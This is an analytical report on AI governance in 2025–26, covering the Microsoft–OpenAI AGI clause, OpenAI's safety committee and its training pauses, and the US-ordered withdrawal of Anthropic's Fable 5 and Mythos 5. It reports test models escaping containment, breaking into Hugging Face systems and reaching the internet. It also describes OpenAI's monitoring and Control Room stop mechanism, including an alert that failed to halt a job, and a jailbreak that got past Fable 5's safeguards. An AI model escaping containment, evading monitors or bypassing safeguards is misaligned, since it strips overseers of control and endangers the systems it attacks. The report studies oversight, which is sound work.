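The October terms came under strain in February 2026, when Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

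On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed. Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Microsoft got public confirmation that its licence was still exclusive and that it would receive a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. It also kept the exclusive right to host "stateless" API calls, in which the model handles each request without memory of earlier ones. OpenAI got Microsoft's public acceptance that the contract had always allowed partnerships like the one with Amazon.

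The unchanged terms lasted two months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced an amendment under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley reached the same conclusion. The table compares Microsoft's rights under the two agreements.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
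|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, with or without AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence and of the API on Azure | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |

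The announcement left out research methods, so the panel may still have a small role in the full contract. AGI no longer affects the large sums or the main licence.

Microsoft presented the change as adding certainty, writing that the "greater predictability in the amended agreement" would help both companies build and operate AI at scale. OpenAI (2026) published the same text and also had reasons to want certainty. Under the October terms, its revenue payments could have continued indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. The amended agreement gave the payments an end date and a maximum. It kept the same rate, which Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* had put at 20 per cent of revenue in 2024. OpenAI could also sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Heath judged that access to more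 computing power mattered more to OpenAI than the AGI clause.

Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, and no declaration could interrupt OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. According to Foley, OpenAI also accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

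In return, Microsoft gave up exclusivity, which had become less valuable to the company. Microsoft had launched three AI models of its own, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*, and was also working with Anthropic. Like the owner of Hart's power plant, Microsoft had made itself less dependent on a single supplier. It had less need to control OpenAI's newest technology, but its cloud business still depended heavily on OpenAI's spending.

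### A safeguard or a bargaining chip

One can read this history as OpenAI gradually trading away a safeguard. In 2019 its controlling charity, which had no duty to shareholders, could withhold the most powerful AI from Microsoft, which had such a duty. By April 2026 the charity had given up that right in exchange for a new corporate structure, more computing power and lower payments. Microsoft's licence now covers systems that OpenAI's founders thought no ordinary company should control. The licence's safety guardrails may be strict, but neither company has publicly explained what they are or who enforces them.

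On the other reading, the clause was a vague commercial trigger that would never have worked as a safety power. Suppose OpenAI had found that a finished model could help people carry out devastating cyberattacks. To use the clause, the board would have had to show that the model outperformed people at most valuable work and, after 2023, that it could earn about $100 billion. Neither finding has much to do with cyberattacks. Even a successful declaration would have stopped only Microsoft from getting the model, and OpenAI could still have released it. OpenAI's safety committee is much better suited to such a case because it can hold back a release, a power it kept through both agreements.

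The second reading is more convincing for the clause that the companies retired in 2026. The first is more convincing for the original 2019 clause, if the danger in question is a profit-seeking company's control of AGI. That clause addressed the danger directly, if crudely. The profit test had already removed most of this protection in 2023, because by the time a company reaches $100 billion in profits, it has had ample time to benefit from the technology and become powerful through it. If The Information's account is accurate, the main loss came in an undisclosed agreement two years before the public negotiations, and OpenAI mostly traded away leverage in 2025 and 2026.

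Dropping the clause may have made it easier to discuss AI's capabilities honestly. While billions of dollars depended on what counted as AGI, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it. The April terms removed most of those incentives.

The power to end Microsoft's rights clearly failed the first of the three tests of survival, because it did not stay in the contract. The second test, use, has no clear answer. OpenAI was nowhere near $100 billion in profits, but the older definition of artificial general intelligence was so loose that nobody could have shown whether the board should already have used the power. The third test never applied, because the board made no declaration for Microsoft to resist. In November 2023 Microsoft had helped to reverse a board decision within days of hearing about it. This time it removed the board's power to decide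 before the board had used it, through ordinary negotiation with OpenAI, which wanted something in return.

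## OpenAI's safety committee and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a new model. Its members are directors of the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025, the same week as OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, the attorneys general of California and Delaware finished examining OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and agreed not to oppose it. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions about who would decide questions of safety, which gave the committee's powers outside protection. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its own training and testing several times, which gave the first public evidence of how such halts work.

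### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI originally wanted to end the non-profit's oversight of its business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could intervene because under state law she represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. After they pressed the company, it left the non-profit in control, with the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors.

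Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk by measures up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model falls below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. The committee needs only its own judgement to act, whereas the AGI clause was a poor safeguard partly because its trigger was so hard to establish. This makes the committee's power more useful in an unforeseen emergency but less predictable for partners, since a model that passes every published test may still not be released on time.

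The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Under a right of approval, the company has to wait until the committee agrees, whereas a power to halt works only if the committee notices a problem and acts. The strength of this right depends on what "effective" means and what counts as safety and security, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets either. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not training runs, so to stop a run the committee would have to rely on the approval right or on its general authority to oversee "model development and deployment".

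On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule applies to the committee's decisions. It is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, and it excludes Microsoft's interests as both a shareholder and a supplier. A director could still argue that losing a partner's money or computing power would damage the mission, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that argument from an ordinary commercial one.

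The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the non-profit's board. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that he misinformed them about safety reviews. Kolter's access partly addresses that problem, but it helps only if the corporation's directors are well informed.

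Under the memorandum, only the state is entitled to notice. The non-profit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the corporation;
- a change to the corporation's mission;
- a material reduction in the non-profit's special share rights, including its sole right to appoint directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

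OpenAI must also give advance notice, with no minimum period, of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general is likewise entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. The memorandum does not require the committee to warn anyone before it halts a release, and it does not mention commercial partners.

These rules make it harder to bargain away the committee's power in private, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause in 2023. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would breach the agreement. A smaller change, such as a narrower definition of safety, might require only notice to the attorney general, who would not have an automatic veto.

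### Two formal delays

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by requesting more information before a final review, and that it had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

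This is the best available evidence that an AI company's safety body can stop something and have the decision stand. However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If OpenAI had not yet announced a launch date, partners may never have known about the delay. The lack of pushback may therefore show only that the delays caused little disruption.

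The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee that refuses to complete its review until it has more data avoids approving a model it knows too little about, without having to accuse anyone of proposing something dangerous. This works for a release, which can wait, but would not help with a training run that is already causing harm.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in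 many well-defended systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had exceeded High, the level below.

Most of the halts that followed affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Some also affected inference, the running of an existing model. The table shows the sequence.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When it told the public |
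|---|---|---|---|
| July | Inference with leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | By 18 August |
| From about 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's possible Critical rating | 7 August |
| Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Both concerns | 18 August |
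| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Lack of enough evidence that the model would behave and the safeguards would work | 18 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's brief access to the internet | About 25 September |

OpenAI never stopped all development, and its first pause was narrower and more complicated than press accounts suggested. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had halted development of its models in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several partial halts. It gives no dates for the two-week pause but refers to it in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it must have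 begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. It could have begun in late July.

Much work continued during the pauses. OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way for research models to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. Astra training that met the new rules continued, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. While the largest run was on hold, the company trained and tested smaller ones to see how the models behaved. It still described the new security measures as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

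OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to *Not For Private Gain*. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the next failure came on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

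Reports also disagree about this second pause. Condon dated the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate failure on 20 September. By OpenAI's dates, the pause had begun five days before the public heard of it.

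The company took even longer to announce that training had resumed, waiting until 23 October, three weeks after the event, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. In August it had given the news about Astra to a journalist first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. Neither of OpenAI's two main posts that month mentions any earlier warning to Microsoft, Amazon or other commercial partners. Unless they were warned privately, they learned of the halts when everyone else did.

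### Who gave the orders

The safety committee probably did not order these pauses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. In both August posts, OpenAI described the halts as its own decisions and did not mention the committee. It has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed the Hugging Face incident.

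This distinction limits what the pauses show about emergency powers. They show that OpenAI's executives will stop valuable work when they are alarmed, even at a cost they admit was large, but not that the committee could force an equally costly pause on executives who disagreed. Executives who order a pause can also end it, and they answer for the company's commercial results as well as its safety.

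The weeks before the break-in are a less favourable example. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related server failure on 4 July, the company made a repair and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Staff had the power to stop the tests and arguably had grounds to use it, but they did not see the danger. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, the committee could not have acted on the problem, even with complete legal authority.

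It is harder to judge whether OpenAI lifted the first pause too early. The company had promised to gather more evidence before proceeding with its largest run, and it had tightened its security in the meantime, so impatience alone does not explain the restart. No source reports that a partner asked for the restart. But OpenAI was planning to release Astra soon, and the failure on 20 September showed that its containment still had gaps. On 22 October, after the second restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

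### A faster way to stop a job

In August, people at OpenAI made most decisions about halting a job. Automated monitors examined what a model was doing, and OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

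This rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, but it worked only if alerts led to action. TechSpot reported that the automatic stop failed in the September incident. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, likewise linked the company's later reforms to an alert that had not led to the expected halt.

OpenAI announced a replacement in November, in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Control Room is a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works:

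1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for it.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make it instant. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. This can interrupt work unnecessarily, but it prevents a fault from leaving a dangerous job running. By November the system covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models.

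The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic monitor has triggered the stop. Under the August procedure, the alert and the investigation could together take an hour. OpenAI has shortened this for the clearest cases. Training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Ambiguous behaviour still requires judgement, and being able to stop a job faster does not make people more willing to stop it.

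OpenAI has also begun to require more justification before work starts or continues. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Three days before the second restart, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The proposal was based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation, although OpenAI described safety cases for AI as an aspiration.

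Reviews of this kind could make emergency halts rarer, and they suit partners better because they happen at known points in a model's development. They also add a recurring expense. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors.

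### Why partners may have tolerated the pauses

Reports of the pauses mention no objection from Microsoft, Amazon or another commercial partner. The most likely reason is that the pauses barely affected them. Everything OpenAI listed as stopped was internal research, training or testing, so customers could keep using the models they already had. OpenAI's leaders stayed in place, and no partner lost a contractual right. Of the four kinds of predictability partners want, only notice was missing, and notice matters little to a customer whose service is not about to change.

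Control Room governs research jobs, while OpenAI's products have their own arrangements for withdrawing models and handling emergencies, as 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI can therefore shut down an entire research programme in under a minute without interrupting service to paying customers.

Cloud providers were also fairly well protected. OpenAI had already committed to very large purchases from Microsoft and Amazon. If it owes that money whether or not it uses the machines, a two-week pause costs OpenAI far more than it costs the providers. OpenAI bore most of the loss from its own decision to pause.

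Partners may have had reasons besides uninterrupted service to tolerate the pauses. The pauses were short, and after the Hugging Face break-in partners had their own reasons to want better security, since an escaped model could attack them too. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Public pressure also favoured caution, and a partner that complained about a halt in those weeks would have looked reckless. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for a slowdown, although President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

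A much longer pause would help distinguish between these explanations. Slower work on Astra could have hurt distributors that were waiting to sell it, but by September OpenAI was again planning a release "soon". If a halt made partners wait many months for a model they had paid for or built products around, uninterrupted access to older models might not satisfy them, especially if a rival had released something better. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again.

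### Doubts about the committee's independence

Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the committee may be too weak to supervise the company. The non-profit is supposed to control the company, but every non-profit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's agreement with California required a second director to serve only on the non-profit's board within a year of the restructuring. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named one.

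The company had instead added two people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a business that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website. This brings a commercial partner's interests closer to the safety body than Microsoft's observer seat did in 2023, because directors, unlike observers, can vote. A customer's chief executive has an interest in uninterrupted service and might learn of a planned withdrawal before other customers. Both men must consider only the mission on questions of safety, and directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties. It is still hard to check whether a conflict of interest has influenced a decision, even though these measures forbid it.

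The group's complaint about staff may be more serious. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the non-profit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to manage its grants. The non-profit also had no chief executive. Without its own staff, the committee has to learn about dangerous models from the managers developing them, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms gives those managers much of the real authority. The memorandum offers a remedy by requiring the corporation to supply the people and resources that the non-profit reasonably needs, and by letting the non-profit's board settle any disagreement. But almost all of that board's members are also directors of the corporation.

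OpenAI's written rules are also inconsistent about stopping development. Not For Private Gain reads the *Preparedness Framework* as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until safeguards are ready. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. The second document omits that commitment and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI can face penalties under the Californian law for breaking the narrower rules, but regulators are less able to enforce the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the commitment to stop development.

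OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In its August post it promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, which dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter's testimony is the strongest answer to the charge that the committee has no real power, but he gave it before the Hugging Face break-in, when the committee had dealt only with delays that nobody resisted. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

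## The worldwide withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

OpenAI's training pauses left its customers' products running, but Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when the company switched them off for everyone on the evening of 12 June 2026. The order came from the US government, acting under its export control powers, rather than from a safety body inside Anthropic, but this is still the best observed case of a leading AI model going out of service almost without notice. Nolan noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public already used widely.

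The two models are one system with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the underlying system better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and almost any person. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards.

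### From release to return

The table combines Anthropic's own dates with press accounts. Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
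| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

The 90 minutes ended at about 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter that allowed no further time. It required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Anthropic complied in less than five hours.

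The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though customers had none in either account. The Anthropic source said the 1 p.m. call was the first sign of a national security concern and that officials gave no details of the concern. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Both accounts could be accurate if the two sides discussed the jailbreak that morning as a defect to repair and not yet as a national security threat.

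Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks broke off two days later without agreement. Anthropic then put forward one of its founders, Tom Brown, to meet Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, to go to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He left the ban on Fable 5 in place. The government evidently worried more about how many unknown users could access a model than about how strong its safeguards were.

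Customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud provider probably waited longest. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave 1 July as the date for restoring access through the company's own services. For AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The order had the effect of cutting off US citizens, though it did not tell Anthropic to do so. This happened because US officials apply a "deemed export" standard, under which giving a model to a foreign national counts as exporting it even if that person is in the United States. Blocking foreign countries would therefore not have been enough, since giving access to a French engineer in Chicago or to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees also counted as an export.

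Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It also cannot see many of its users, because they use products that other businesses have built on its models, and their requests come from those businesses' software. The company was threatened with penalties and had no time to build a checking system, so it suspended access for everyone.

The breadth of the stop thus depended much more on what Anthropic could tell about its users than on what the government feared. A safety body inside a company would face the same limitation. If it can only cut off every customer at once, each use of that power may disrupt partners more than the danger requires. The partial return of 26 June was possible because Mythos 5 went to a list of named organisations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients,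 advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order narrower but would somewhat reduce privacy.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models through AWS. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found prompts that made it give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials that he had arranged for another purpose. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that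 he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

That account came from people familiar with Amazon, and in it the company seems hardly involved. A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. It is unclear whether Jassy expected a shutdown. Amazon stayed out of the negotiations afterwards. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their employer having "snitched".

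Amazon's warning triggered the withdrawal, but the administration was already close to acting. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, although Anthropic quickly cut off its access when they asked. The government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

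So far in this history, commercial partners have resisted sudden stops or wanted protection from them. Amazon, as both an owner and a seller, had the usual reasons to want Fable 5 kept in service, yet it supplied the evidence that led to the model's withdrawal. It also had a reason to speak up, because it runs computer systems for many businesses that a misused model could help to attack. With its own researchers and access to the model, it could establish the facts for itself, which a part-time safety committee often cannot do.

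When a partner takes its findings to the government, the company loses control of the timing. Jassy's call came only two days after the release of Fable 5, so Anthropic had very little time to investigate the report and decide for itself whether to suspend the model.

### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on X that weekend that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the export order as a reluctant last step. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or started fixing the jailbreak, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Officials said they had singled out Anthropic because no other model on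 the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release.

Nolan also cited a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

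Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the withdrawal, described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing with the US and British governments and others. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release anything. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

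Anthropic later published comparisons in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people normally ask when defending a system. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the order's legal basis "very shaky" because Congress had not written the export laws with publicly available AI services in mind.

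Anthropic has the stronger argument about the finding itself, even though it ran most of the tests and gave Moussouris the report. The government had a better case about uncertainty. Somebody had got past the safeguards on an exceptionally capable hacking tool within two days of its release, and on Friday afternoon nobody could be sure how much further the technique might go. That could justify a short suspension while experts checked, but it does not explain an order based on nationality, which as written would have left the model available to American criminals.

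The repair took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By the time the government lifted the controls, it had obtained a real repair and promises from Anthropic that went well beyond the fault: earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

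### What customers lost, and what they got back

Customers lost access to Anthropic's most capable public model but kept all its older ones. The obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best generally available model until that week. Fable 5 already passed requests to Opus 4.8 whenever its safeguards blocked them, so many users had been relying on Opus 4.8 without choosing it.

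The interruption quickly affected businesses that resold access. Vercel, which offers developers many companies' models through a single gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all users and told them it did not know "if or when" the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, but he did not describe any resulting harm.

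Compensation was modest and went mainly to individual subscribers. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June, according to a Forbes report relayed by Tech Jack Solutions, which could not confirm the details with Anthropic. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay per use. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. After complaints, Anthropic moved the date to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026), and later to 19 July. Some subscribers then received one-time credits, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*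 described as help with the move to paid use, not as compensation for the outage. Neither of Anthropic's two main statements offered businesses anything for the lost weeks.

The measured effect on Anthropic was small and brief. Its revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but had recovered by the time the press article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* appeared later that summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on the spending records of American businesses, found that 43.5 per cent of them paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. That figure includes businesses that spent very little, and it excludes the foreign customers who were most exposed to an order about nationality.

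Sales of Fable 5 itself are harder to interpret. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that the model accounted for 11 per cent of companies' spending with Anthropic two months after its release, and described this share as disappointing. But Fable 5 was expensive, and in late July Anthropic launched a cheaper model, Opus 5, that soon overtook it in business spending. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admitted was losing it goodwill. Any of these could have held back sales even without the withdrawal.

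### What the contracts allowed

Anthropic's standard business terms left customers with almost no claim against it. One clause lets Anthropic suspend service, without liability, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it to the customer. Anthropic must then try to resume service once the reason for the suspension has ended. *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that the clause was already in place on 11 May, a month before the order.

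That clause fits some customers better than others. Suppose a hospital in Ohio had employed only US citizens. The order would not have prohibited Anthropic from serving it, but Anthropic would still have cut it off because it could not distinguish it from other customers. The company could argue that its belief was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also rely on the clause's provision for rising costs, since checking every user's nationality would have been expensive.

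Even if the suspension clause did not apply, a customer would face other obstacles. Many technology suppliers sign service-level agreements, which promise that a service will be available for a stated share of each month and give customers credits if it is not. Anthropic's standard terms include no such promise. They offer the service "as available", disclaim any warranty that it will be uninterrupted, and exclude liability for the cost of buying a substitute. A business that moved its work to a more expensive rival on 13 June would have had to pay the difference itself. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

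The force majeure clause in the same terms is one sentence long. Unlike the equivalent clauses at AWS and OpenAI, it does not list government action, although a binding order from the Commerce Department is a very clear example of force majeure. A customer might still argue that Anthropic had some control over the outcome, because by Sacks's account it could have avoided the order by fixing or pausing the model when asked. Anthropic would probably never need to answer that argument, because the suspension clause protects it whether or not it had control.

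AWS could pass the interruption on to its customers under its exceptions for emergencies and for the loss of a third party's technology. Cloud service-level agreements also commonly exclude outages that the provider could not control, so a customer who had bought Fable 5 through AWS would have struggled to claim even a credit. Anthropic's terms also let it suspend customers if one of its vendors cuts it off. Because each supplier was protected if the one above it stopped service, the loss fell on the businesses at the end of the supply chain.

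Individual subscribers had slightly different terms. According to ConductAtlas, as of May Anthropic promised to try to give them advance notice of a suspension unless the law or a court required otherwise. It could also act without notice "to prevent harm". This is closer to a safety exception than anything in the business terms, but the clause concerns one person's access and does not mention withdrawing a model from everyone. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* lets European and British subscribers claim a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced for what they have used. Anyone there who subscribed on release day to try Fable 5 could have claimed this refund without mentioning the outage.

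### How much the partners tolerated

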